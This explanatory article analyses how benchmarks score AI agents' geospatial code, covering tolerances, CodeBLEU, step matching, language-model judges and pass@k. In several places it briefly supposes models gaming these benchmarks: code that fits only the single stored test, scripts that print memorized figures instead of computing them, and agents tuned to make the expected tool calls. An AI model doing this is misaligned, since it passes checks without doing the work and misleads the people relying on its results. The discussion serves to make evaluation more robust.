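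For a building of 1,000 square metres, this allows an error of about 0.1 square metres. The tolerance is stricter still for the NDVI task in the Randstad, where the answers have four decimals. At an NDVI of 0.8000, the permitted difference is about 0.00008, so 0.8001 fails. This strictness is fair when the input pixels and the formula are fixed, because correct answers can then differ only by tiny rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

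The second measure, the quantitative closeness score, runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit by formula. It combines three kinds of comparison:

- For numbers, it is one minus the average relative error.
- For categories, such as land-cover classes, it uses F1, a standard measure that combines the share of the output that is right with the share of the reference that the output recovers.
- For shapes, it also uses F1, after deciding which shapes in the output correspond to one in the reference. Two polygons correspond if their overlap is at least half of the area they cover together. Points and lines have to lie within a set distance.

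A missing file scores 0, but the rules are otherwise lenient. A square field 100 metres wide can sit 33 metres too far east and still count as found. If the added constant in the older Sentinel-2 collection turned every NDVI of 0.80 into 0.53, the column would still get more than half of its credit. The formulas for numbers and categories also use only the rows that the checker could pair, so a file with a tenth of the rows can score very well. Pothuri and colleagues therefore also report the share of reference rows recovered, which ranged from 83% to 89% across the models.

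### Results for six models, July 2026

Pothuri and colleagues ran each model once on each of the 349 tasks, with up to 50 tool calls per task. The table gives strict success rates as percentages, except in the closeness column.

| Model | All tasks | Closeness, all tasks | Joining and geocoding | Overlay and suitability | Spatial patterns | Remote sensing | Terrain and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
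| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7 | 0.663 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 23.1 | 37.8 | 19.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 29.5 | 0.606 | 30.2 | 34.4 | 23.1 | 33.3 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5 | 0.595 | 31.2 | 27.7 | 21.2 | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 0.538 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8 | 0.436 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3 | 0.380 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 |

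All six were behind the strongest models by December 2026, so the table is of little use for judging what the best current agents can do. It is more useful for seeing how the two scores differ.

Average closeness is two to three times the strict success rate, and Pothuri and colleagues conclude that a typical failed run recovers much of the intended result. That holds better for some models than for others. The closeness average includes successful runs, and if each of those counts as 1, the failed runs average about 0.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 0.29 for GPT-OSS-120B. Because the formulas are generous, 0.29 suggests that GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs typically recover little of the intended result.

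The remote-sensing family, the closest to an Earth Engine script, has 45 tasks on aerial photographs and other images, such as masking pixels, classifying land cover or averaging NDVI within each municipality. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 17 of the 45, Claude 4.6 Opus 15 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 11. DeepSeek scored higher than Claude on closeness, 0.636 against 0.546, because Claude's failures were further off or it more often delivered no file at all. A user who will check and repair the output may therefore prefer DeepSeek, but one who will feed it straight into another program needs exact answers, which Claude gave more often.

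The terrain family has 63 tasks that start from an elevation grid and derive slopes, drainage or watersheds. Averaged over the six models, it has the second-lowest strict success of the five families, at about 20%, and the highest closeness, at 0.57. Pothuri and colleagues attribute this to long chains of image operations that run to the end but give results just outside the tolerance. For example, in a task to outline all land with a slope under 5%, a slightly different way of resampling the grid might change a cell's slope from 4.99% to 5.01%. The outline would then exclude that cell, and the polygon's area would be off by more than 0.01%.

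But near misses can't be the whole explanation, because failed terrain runs average about 0.47 by the same calculation as above, which is higher than in any other family but far from 1. The family probably mixes real near misses with runs that went badly wrong or produced nothing. Terrain's difficulty also varies by model. It was Gemini 3.1 Pro's worst family and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's second best, although Pothuri and colleagues describe the ranking of the families as consistent.

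### Wrong answers that pass

AutoGEEval's instructions to Qwen2.5-Max asked for several test cases per function, but the finished benchmark has only one for each. A model can therefore pass with code that works only for that case. For example, a model could answer the task above with `image.normalizedDifference(['B8', 'B4'])`, which ignores the `bands` argument, and pass if the stored test uses those two bands. Similarly, a function that should return the absolute value of a number can return the number unchanged and pass if the test number is positive.

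Adding test inputs revealed the same weakness in general coding benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which has a language model write unusual inputs for each HumanEval problem and then alters them automatically to produce many more. On the extended benchmark, which has about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly one in seven of its previously accepted answers were wrong. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions also turned out to have errors.

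Running eighty times as many tests on Earth Engine would take a lot of computation, because each one may process gigabytes of images on Google's servers. Even a few well-chosen inputs would help. For the NDVI script, these could be a field in the southern hemisphere, a month that ends on the 31st with a clear image on that day, and a field with no clear image.

A checker that samples only the centre of a large image can't detect whether a script has clipped the image to the wrong boundary or mishandled the pixels along the edge. Sampling points across the whole image would catch most such errors without more computation, as would checking the image's dimensions and number of valid pixels.

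Comparing features by shape alone is a more serious problem. In the task to compute mean NDVI for each municipality, the shapes are part of the input and the NDVI column is the answer. AutoGEEval's rule would accept any NDVI values because the municipalities' outlines would be identical. The rule applies to 62 of its 1,325 tasks, and a pass means very little for those meant to set or change an attribute. Comparing the columns too, as GISAgentBench does, fixes this.

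Empty reference outputs can also let broken scripts pass. If the reference solution filters out every image by mistake, any script that returns nothing will match it. A good precaution is to reject empty reference outputs unless the task is meant to have one, and to run a few deliberately useless programs through the checker before release, such as programs that return nothing, zero, or their own input. If any of these programs passes a task, that task needs repair.

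A model can also match the correct answer without computing it. Slonim and colleagues put 44 of CBGB's questions to two Gemini models that had no tools and no access to data. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 14.4% of the answers to two significant figures, and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 12.9%. Chance would produce far fewer matches, so the models had presumably memorized some of the figures or could estimate them. The original benchmark makes this harder by requiring code, but a model can still write a script that prints a memorized number.

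### Right answers that fail

The opposite error is to reject an answer that a specialist would accept, often because the task left a choice open. For example, a sound script that computes July NDVI from Landsat images may not match a reference value computed from Sentinel-2. Names can cause the same problem. `reduceRegion` returns a dictionary with the band's name as its key, so a script that renames the band from `nd` to `NDVI` returns the right number under a different key, and a strict comparison of keys rejects it. Benchmark makers can either state the dataset and the names in the task or store several acceptable answers. The first option takes less work and is more common.

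Row order is easier to handle. GISAgentBench ignores row position and pairs rows by the identifier columns that the task names. If that fails, it tries their shapes, then any column with unique values. As a last resort, it picks the pairing that makes the values agree best. This last method can make a wrong file score too high, so Pothuri and colleagues treat closeness scores based on it as upper limits.

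GISAgentBench rejects a file in the wrong CRS even if every feature is in the right place on Earth. This is reasonable because the task names the CRS, and someone who asked for the Dutch national grid would also reject a file in degrees. If a task doesn't name a CRS, the checker should convert both files to the same one before comparing them.

Correct code can fail a test because Earth Engine is overloaded or the calculation takes longer than the test allows. AutoGEEval retries after a server error and, if the error persists, logs it separately from mistakes in the code. Slonim and colleagues stop any run that reaches 30 minutes or 100 calls to the model and score it zero. They dropped one CBGB question because of the time limit. Its reference solution repeats a calculation of several minutes about ten times, and systems generally get it right if they have enough time.

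They also found that in one set-up, where the model could run Python but had no internet connection, it often tried to reach Earth Engine anyway, kept retrying until its budget ran out, and scored zero without giving an answer. The team then told the model what its Python environment lacked and capped web searches at 25 per question, so that it would answer with what it had. A pass rate alone doesn't show these failures, so a benchmark should also report how many runs ended in a timeout or a service error. Outdated reference outputs can also cause correct answers to be rejected, and four of CBGB's answers needed updating before the October 2026 runs.

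The best-known case of tests rejecting correct code comes from general software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. To solve one, a model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and had professional developers screen the tasks for unfair tests. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, both because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

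So even paid professional review left many unfair tests in place, and they became a serious problem only once models could solve most of the other tasks. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. In every 100 tasks, these account for at most 5 of the 67 failures of a model that passes 33%, but could account for 5 of the 10 failures of a model that passes 90%.

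## Scoring by comparison with a reference solution or by a judge

An evaluator can check a script's NDVI value for a field against a stored number, but the answer to many geospatial requests isn't a single number. Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025) tested agents in *GeoBenchX* on one-sentence requests of the kind a report writer might send to a GIS colleague. An answer could include several maps, a table, some figures and a paragraph of explanation, and they considered it impractical to write a complete reference answer for every task. One task is to compare freshwater withdrawal between African countries with and without significant railway networks. They accept four responses: separate maps of railways and water use, one combined map, statistics for two groups with an assumed threshold, or a refusal because "significant" is too vague.

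Evaluators in this position usually compare the code or the steps with a reference solution, or have a person or a language model grade the work. Comparing code requires the fewest resources, since evaluators don't need data or a software licence and don't have to run anything.

### BLEU, CodeBLEU and two swapped bands

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a human translation. For code, it compares tokens, which are names, numbers, quoted strings and punctuation marks. Its first component, p₁, is the share of generated tokens that also occur in the reference solution, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for runs of two, three and four consecutive tokens. A run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it more often does not raise the score.

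BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is e^(1 − r/c) if the generated code is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. Here r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the generated code.

CodeBLEU, a version for programs from 2020, averages BLEU with three other scores. With the usual equal weights, the formula is:

CodeBLEU = ¼ × (n-gram match + weighted n-gram match + syntax match + data-flow match)

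The n-gram match is BLEU, and the weighted version counts the programming language's keywords, such as `def` and `return`, more heavily. The syntax match compares the syntax trees that a parser builds from the two programs. The data-flow match compares which variables feed into which others.

The Flevoland script shows how these measures can go wrong. Suppose its reference solution computes NDVI with `normalizedDifference(['B8', 'B4'])`, and two models replace that line as follows:

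```python
# Model 1: bands reversed
ndvi = composite.normalizedDifference(['B4', 'B8'])

# Model 2: formula written out
nir = composite.select('B8')
red = composite.select('B4')
ndvi = nir.subtract(red).divide(nir.add(red)).rename('nd')
```

For the example pixel from the first section, Model 2 gets the right NDVI and Model 1 the wrong sign. The full reference script has 172 tokens without its comments, and if everything else stays the same, BLEU ranks the two the wrong way round:

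| Script | NDVI of the pixel | BLEU against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Model 1, bands reversed | −0.80 | 0.98 |
| Model 2, formula written out | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The other parts of CodeBLEU don't help. Reversing two strings leaves the shape of the syntax tree and the flow between variables unchanged, so Model 1 should get full marks for both and a CodeBLEU of about 0.99. Model 2 has two new variables and a different tree, so it loses marks on every part.

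This mistake is realistic. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists reversed band numbers among the errors in pilot runs, when models wrote code in one pass without running it. The score of 0.82 also makes the measure look better than it is, because a real model would choose its own variable names and order of steps, which would lower a correct script's score much further.

### CodeBLEU on 50 GIS tasks

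Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GeoAnalystBench*, used CodeBLEU to score code that six models from 2023 to early 2025 wrote for 50 GIS tasks. Much of the reference code calls ArcPy, the Python library of the commercial program ArcGIS. They weighted the four parts of CodeBLEU 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which favours structure over wording. The last column below applies those weights to the published scores for each part.

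| Model | Published CodeBLEU | N-gram | Weighted n-gram | Syntax | Data flow | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.390 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.563 | 0.282 | 0.290 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.532 | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.358 | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.544 | 0.299 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.471 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.319 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.487 | 0.291 | 0.251 |
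| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.272 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.405 | 0.265 | 0.216 |

The published totals are 0.06 to 0.10 higher than the totals recalculated from the published component scores. The recalculated totals put Gemini ahead of Claude and CodeLlama ahead of Llama. GPT-4o mini comes first and DeepSeek-R1 7B last in both rankings, but the order in between isn't reliable.

The n-gram scores are all below 0.08, so the generated scripts shared very little wording with the experts' code. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to varied implementations, which is reasonable, but they also suggest that a higher CodeBLEU means a lower risk of execution errors. Their results tables can't support that suggestion because they don't show how many scripts ran or produced the right output.

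Han and colleagues later tried the same 50 tasks with agents that could run and revise their code, and their results count against the idea. GPT-5.4 completed every task in all three runs and had a CodeBLEU of 0.172. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a much smaller model, completed 52% and scored 0.162. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest CodeBLEU of the six models, 0.126, although it completed 97% of the tasks and tied for the most accurate output. The output of a completed task didn't necessarily match the expected output. Its accuracy, scored separately from 0 to 1, averaged 0.56 for GPT-5.4, 0.55 for Qwen and 0.64 for DeepSeek. These CodeBLEU scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because Han and colleagues used equal weights and rewrote all 50 reference solutions for open-source libraries, and CodeBLEU depends on which of several correct programs is stored as the reference.

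Han and colleagues instead recommend extracting only the GIS operations from each script, such as buffers, overlays and spatial joins, and comparing the two sets. This ignores variable names and layout, and separates GPT-5.4 (0.60) from Qwen (0.50) more clearly. But Model 1 would still get full marks because it calls the same operation as the reference, while Model 2 might lose marks for writing out the formula.

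### Comparing the steps

An agent that works through fixed tools leaves a list of tool calls, which an evaluator can compare with the list in the reference solution. *GeoAgentBench* (53 tasks, 117 tools) does this in four ways:

- **Any order** compares the two sets of tools, and counts both missing and unnecessary ones against the agent.
- **In order** finds the longest series of reference steps that the agent performed in the right sequence, with other steps allowed in between, and divides it by the number of reference steps.
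- **Exact match** counts how many steps agree from the start until the first difference, and divides by the same number.
- **Parameters** checks whether the agent also gave each tool the right settings.

Suppose the reference solution for mean NDVI by municipality has five steps: compute NDVI, repair the municipality shapes, average the pixels in each municipality, join the averages to the shapes, and save the file. An agent swaps the first two steps but produces an identical file, because neither step depends on the other. It scores 100% for any-order matching, 80% for in-order matching, and 0% for exact matching.

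If the agent also reverses the two bands, every NDVI value has the wrong sign, but the first three scores don't change. Only the parameter score can reflect the mistake. For that score, *GeoAgentBench* uses the agent's last call to each tool, so an agent isn't penalised for an early attempt it later corrected. It also accepts different names for intermediate files, as long as the agent uses them consistently and the files exist.

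Every task in *GeoAgentBench* ends in a map. GPT-4o compares the agent's map with the reference map and scores it from 0 to 100 for accurate data and suitable style. GPT-4o is also the agent in the results below, where it worked in four ways.

| How GPT-4o worked | Tools in any order, % | Tools in order, % | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called tools directly | 69.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Planned everything, then followed the plan rigidly | 83.6 | 61.6 | 3.7 |
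| Reasoned before each step | 80.7 | 61.7 | 55.6 |
| Planned, then adapted as it went | 79.6 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

The rigid planner chose the best set of tools but made by far the worst maps. It fixed its plan before seeing any results, so one wrong file path or coordinate system could stop every later step, and it had no way to recover. Its tool list still looked good, and an evaluator who saw only the in-order scores would think the last three methods were equally capable.

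The map scores also have problems. GPT-4o graded its own maps, and although it graded each one three times, repetition can only show that its grades are consistent. A map's score also reflects both the analysis and the drawing. When Han and colleagues used a different model to grade maps, a third of those from their single agents got 2 out of 5 or less for completing the task, even where the analysis had run to the end. The usual reasons were missing legends, wrong colour scales, and maps that cut off part of the area. Still, a drop from above 50 to below 4 is too large to be explained by a judge's preferences.

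Workflows with similar steps can also produce different analyses. One task from Zhang and colleagues asks for the hot spots of car crashes in Brevard County, Florida. The expert's workflow and GPT-4o mini's both select crashes, attach them to roads, calculate crash rates and run a hot-spot analysis. The expert's map shows dangerous stretches of road, while the map from GPT-4o mini's code shows clusters of crash points. A transport department deciding which road to repair would need the expert's map.

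### A correlation of 0.99

In July 2026, Pothuri and colleagues measured both steps and outputs for the same runs. Their six agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks under the strict success rate. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99 across the six models, where 1 would put the points exactly on a rising straight line.

The share of required operations could probably have ranked these six models, but it can't replace the success rate, because a correlation between two measures doesn't show how far apart their values are. From the weakest agent to the strongest, the share of operations rises by 15 percentage points and the success rate by 21. If that trend continued, an agent that performed every required operation would still solve only about 57% of the tasks. This is a rough extrapolation from six models, but it shows how misleading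 "83% of the required operations" would be as an estimate of correct work.

The correlation also uses averages for whole models, so it doesn't show whether a particular run is right. In 14.1% of the failed runs that Pothuri and colleagues analysed, the agent performed every required operation in a valid order but still produced a wrong output. Their comparison groups operations into coarse categories, so it can miss a wrong choice within a category or a wrong setting.

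All six agents also used the same tools, instructions and working method. The relationship can easily break when the method changes, as the rigid planner in *GeoAgentBench* shows. It would also weaken if developers trained agents to score well on steps, since an agent can learn to make the expected calls without getting their settings right. Pothuri and colleagues sensibly use step comparison only for diagnosis, to help distinguish a poor plan from a good plan carried out badly.

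### Language models that compare steps

Rigid matching rules can't be used without marking solutions down for harmless differences, so Krechetova and Kochedykov had language models compare the steps in an agent's solution with those in a reference. Each of their 202 tasks has one or more reference solutions, written as a short series of tool calls with comments on which variations matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 each judged whether the agent's solution matched a reference fully, partly or not at all, and the published results are averages across the three models.

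To check the judges, the two researchers scored solutions to 44 tasks by hand. Claude's scores matched theirs on 91%, GPT-4o's on 86% and Gemini's on 82%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had used the same 44 tasks to tune the judges' instructions. All three judges were also among the seven models under test.

The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. On the 104 tasks that could be solved with the available tools and data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a full match on 53%. On the other 98, where the right response was to reject the task, o3-mini did best with 76%, but it matched only 21% of the solvable ones and seems to have rejected tasks too readily. Krechetova and Kochedykov report the two groups separately, which is important because an agent that rejected everything would match at least 49% of the whole benchmark. By the published figures, only GPT-4o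 did better, at about 51%.

### Human graders

At first, the judges were mostly people. For GeoCode-Bench in October 2024, Hou and colleagues had experts run the generated code on the platform it was written for and score how well it executed. Five experts also rated the readability of each answer from 1 to 10, with the answers in random order and the models' names removed. GPT-4 graded whether the code used the right data source, place and dates, although it was one of the 21 models under test.

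With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's code scored 0.964 for readability and 0.584 for execution. Experts found the code almost perfectly clear even though much of it didn't work properly, so a reviewer who only reads a script could easily overrate it.

The approach also required a lot of expert labor. With 250 code-writing questions, 21 models and five experts, readability alone took 26,250 ratings for each style of prompting. Repeating that work every time a new model comes out is impractical, which is the main reason for using language models as judges.

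### Checking a judge against experts

Slonim and colleagues published the most careful check of a geospatial judge so far, in October 2026. Their judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores answers to GeoExpertQueries, the open-ended problems with expert workflows. It reads the question, the expert workflow, and a record of what the agent did and answered. It gives 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how useful the analysis would be to an expert. Slonim and colleagues average the scores from three independent runs of the judge.

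The instructions give no credit for a step that the agent only describes, or that relies on coordinates or statistics from the model's memory. They allow the agent to use another dataset or tool if an expert would accept the result as equally good. A cruder substitute, such as counting the population of a whole district instead of the people inside the flooded area, loses marks according to how much it harms the answer.

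To validate the judge, three experts rated 69 of these records as good, partial or poor, without knowing the judge's score or which system produced each record. The main measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the three experts | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the judge added as a fourth rater | 0.57 |
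| Agreement with the judge replacing one expert | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| Rank correlation between the judge and the experts' average | 0.72 |
| Typical gap between the judge and that average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Average of judge minus experts | +0.01 |

The judge therefore behaves much like another expert. But 0.56 is only moderate agreement, and with 69 records the plausible range is 0.42 to 0.67. The experts often disagreed about what counts as a good analysis, even when looking at the same workflow, and a judge can't be much more reliable than the people it is compared with.

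A typical gap of 0.20 is large for a single answer, since it is two-fifths of the distance between "partial" and "good". The errors average close to zero, so they should mostly cancel out over many answers. The judge is therefore better suited to comparing two systems over dozens of problems than to deciding whether to trust one flood map.

All 69 records came from systems with Google's geospatial tools, so the experts didn't check the judge on a model working alone or with only basic tools such as web search, although the study scores those systems too. This probably matters little for the large differences, because the instructions give no credit for answers from memory. However, it is unclear whether the judge is fair to an unusual but sound analysis built from web searches. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded systems that ran on the same model, and averaging over both tested models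 could hide a small bias towards its own work.

A more serious limitation is that the instructions tell the judge not to deduct marks for technical details such as projections or units. This avoids penalizing harmless differences in format, but it can also let real errors through, such as an area calculated in square degrees. Silent errors in geospatial scripts are often of this kind. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show agreement with the experts' process and don't establish that the results are correct.

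### Partial credit for good guesses

Slonim and colleagues also tested replacing a strict numerical rule with a judge. They took the answers to 44 of CBGB's questions, which normally have to match to two significant figures, and rescored them with a second judge that they had built for their GeoKTools benchmark. This judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it is. It has no fixed tolerance and rates how serious an error is based on the units and the subject.

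| Systems | Strict score | Change with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Without access to the satellite data | 13 to 20 | +31 to +41 |
| With geospatial tools | 85 to 88 | about +8 |

The ranking stayed the same, but the systems without the data now appeared to get roughly half of the benchmark right because they had recalled or looked up plausible figures. For example, the United States watershed covers 3.08 million hectares. A guess of 3.3 million fails the strict rule but is only 7% off, so a lenient judge may give it most of the marks.

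The judge followed its instructions, and a fixed formula for closeness would also reward such guesses. An agent that ran the right analysis with a slightly different boundary deserves some credit, but one that remembered a figure from an encyclopedia has shown nothing about its ability to analyse satellite data. Both can give a close answer, and you can't tell from the final number which of these happened. A benchmark that gives partial credit should therefore first check that the agent retrieved and processed the data, as the GeoExpertQueries judge does, and should also publish the strict score.

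### When a judge is defensible

A judge is a reasonable choice when a request has several sound answers and no program could recognise them all. When the task is to find the mean NDVI of one field and the dataset, dates and method are fixed, a simple numerical check is cheaper and more reliable. Many requests fall between these cases, and a program and a judge can share the scoring. For an open-ended question about crop health, a program could check that NDVI values lie between −1 and 1 and that dense summer crops don't have negative values. The judge would then decide whether the agent chose suitable images and dates.

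The judge also needs testing on problems that played no part in tuning it, which GeoBenchX lacked, and on records from every kind of system it will score, which the validation by Slonim and colleagues lacked. Using a judge from a different company than the models under test is safer, or at least having a second judge rescore a sample.

Planting errors would be another useful test of the judge. A benchmark's makers could take 30 runs that experts had approved, reverse the bands in ten, leave the added constant in the Sentinel-2 values in another ten, and measure areas in degrees in the rest. They would then rerun the analyses and give the judge the new records. If its scores barely fall, it is grading how professional the work looks, and its approval shouldn't count as evidence that an answer is right.

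## From single runs to a reported score

A checker passes or fails one answer, but a language model can answer the same request differently each time. It usually picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. At higher settings, one run of the Flevoland request may return a correct script and the next may return one with the bands reversed. A benchmark's makers therefore have to decide how many answers to collect per task, how to combine them, and how much of a difference between two scores to attribute to chance.

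### The pass@k estimator

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated answers to a task is correct. The simplest way to estimate it is to generate k answers and check whether any passes, but each task's result is then all or nothing, which makes the score noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 answers per task, for values of k up to 100, and used all of them to estimate the score.

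Suppose a model writes n answers to a task and c of them are correct. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only wrong ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of drawing k wrong answers, so the chance of drawing at least one right answer is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If three of ten answers are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 35 of those choices contain only wrong answers. The estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. The table also gives the chance that all k answers are right, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

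| k | At least one right (pass@k) | All k right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0 |

Calculating pass@3 directly from the success rate of 0.30, as 1 − 0.70³, gives 0.66 instead of 0.71. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, so its true pass@2 is 0.75. With two answers, the shortcut gives 0 when both are wrong (a quarter of the time), 0.75 when one is right (half the time) and 1 when both are right (a quarter of the time). That averages 0.625, which is too low. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages exactly 0.75.

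The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses the estimator for its primary metric, but the number of answers generated per task varies a lot. For example, *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that StarCoder's developers generated 200 answers per task for open models and 20 for models they reached through a paid service. Generating fewer answers makes the estimator less precise but does not bias it.

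Averaging over tasks can also hide how a model fails. Consider two imaginary models with the same pass@1:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | All of 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every task | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Always solves 30% of the tasks, never the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first model looks much better on pass@5, but many users would prefer the second, because they could learn which requests it handles and trust it with those.

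### When the user can't pick out the right answer

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k answers. A programmer with a good set of tests has something close to that oracle, but someone who asks for the NDVI of a field and gets 0.80, 0.53 and 0.67 from three scripts usually has no comparable way to choose among them.

Chen and colleagues' results show how much of the gain depends on the oracle. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one answer each. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was right for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose one of the 100 without the tests, taking the one whose tokens were likeliest on average according to the model, the figure was 44.5%, so less than a fifth of the improvement remained.

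For a user who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and needs a single result, pass@1 is the right measure, because it is the chance that the result is correct. If a monitoring service has the model write a fresh script for the same field every month, and one wrong month spoils the series, the chance that all k answers are right is the better guide. In the example above, that chance is below 1% for three months, against a pass@3 of 71%. (It would be wiser to have an expert check one script and then reuse it.)

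Many users are somewhere in between, since they notice a crash but not a silent error. Suppose three of ten scripts are right, five crash and two return a plausible wrong number. A user who keeps asking until a script runs will get the right number three times out of five. If two crash and five return plausible wrong numbers, that user will get the right number only three times out of eight, although pass@k is the same. A benchmark should therefore report crashes and wrong outputs separately.

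### AutoGEEval's stability scores

Wu and colleagues generated five answers per task and reported pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 for 18 models from 2023 to early 2025. Their printed formula is 1 − Cₙ/N, where N is the number of generated answers and Cₙ the number of incorrect ones. Taken literally, this is the share of correct answers. But nearly every pass@1 and pass@3 score equals a whole number of tasks out of 1,325 (GPT-4o's 59.02%, for instance, is 782 tasks), so they seem to have instead counted the tasks solved within the first one, three and five attempts. Averaging over all five answers would have given a steadier pass@1 from the same data.

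They found that going from one attempt to three raised scores by a relative average of 12.88%, while going from three to five raised them by only 3.81%. They concluded that developers should concentrate on the first attempt. This advice may be good, but the shrinking gain is weak evidence for it, because gains in pass@k always shrink as k grows. In the ten-answer example, the first two extra attempts add 0.41 and the next two add 0.21, although every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

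The share of tasks a model never solved is more informative. GPT-4o failed about 35% of the tasks on all five attempts. If each task had the same 59% chance of success, it would have failed only about 1% of them all five times. Most of its failures therefore come from tasks it repeatedly gets wrong, and retrying those helps little.

To measure stability, Wu and colleagues calculate a coefficient of variation (CV) across the three scores. They define it as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For GPT-4o, with 59.02, 63.62 and 65.36, that definition gives 0.043, or 0.052 with the version of the standard deviation meant for samples. The preprint's results table has 0.097. That is the difference between pass@5 and pass@1 divided by pass@5:

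(65.36 − 59.02) / 65.36 = 0.097

All 18 values in the preprint's table follow this second formula. The journal version of June 2025 repeats the definition with the standard deviation.

The mismatch matters because the CV feeds into a "stability-adjusted accuracy", defined as pass@5 / (1 + CV). If d is the difference between pass@5 and pass@1, putting the second formula into this definition gives:

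adjusted accuracy = pass@1 + d² / (pass@5 + d)

The last term is small unless d is very large. It adds 0.56 points for GPT-4o and at most 2.91 points for any of the 18 models, so the adjusted accuracy stays close to pass@1. The next table compares the preprint's values with those recalculated from the stated definition.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | CV, preprint | CV, recalculated | Adjusted accuracy, preprint | Adjusted accuracy, recalculated |
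|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.55 | 76.91 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 71.90 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.92 | 67.92 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 64.14 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.23 | 76.68 | 0.215 | 0.100 | 63.14 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.02 | 65.36 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 59.58 | 62.7 |

The choice of formula decides whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 ranks higher, and it can also mislead anyone who compares benchmarks. *GeoJSEval* (2025), which tests code for five JavaScript map libraries, uses the same measures as AutoGEEval. DeepSeek-V3's results on the two benchmarks are nearly equal when both are calculated by the stated definition of CV. However, the reported values are 0.034 in *GeoJSEval*, which follows that definition, and 0.070 in AutoGEEval, which does not, so the model looks twice as stable in JavaScript.

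Even with the arithmetic corrected, the CV would be a poor measure of stability, because it mostly measures how much a model gains from extra attempts. A model that fails the same tasks every time gets a perfect CV of 0. The share of tasks passed all five times would be simpler and more useful, and the five answers per task are already stored. The project's public *Leaderboard for Large Language Models on Geospatial Code Generation* sensibly has columns only for pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5.

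### How far a score could be off

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks it could have contained, and a different sample would give a different score. If each task is simply right or wrong, the usual 95% margin for a score p on N tasks is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 32.7% on GISAgentBench's 349 tasks, this gives a margin of 4.9 points, so the data are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 28% to 38%. The margin shrinks slowly as tasks are added, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,100 tasks.

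| Score | Tasks | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on AutoGEEval, 59.0% | 1,325 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on GISAgentBench, 32.7% | 349 | 4.9 |
| The same, remote-sensing tasks only, 37.8% | 45 | 14 |
| Google's agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro on CBGB, 84.8% | 44 | 11 |

This formula is crude for a test with only 44 questions and a score near the top of the scale. The Wilson formula is better and gives an interval from about 71% to 93%.

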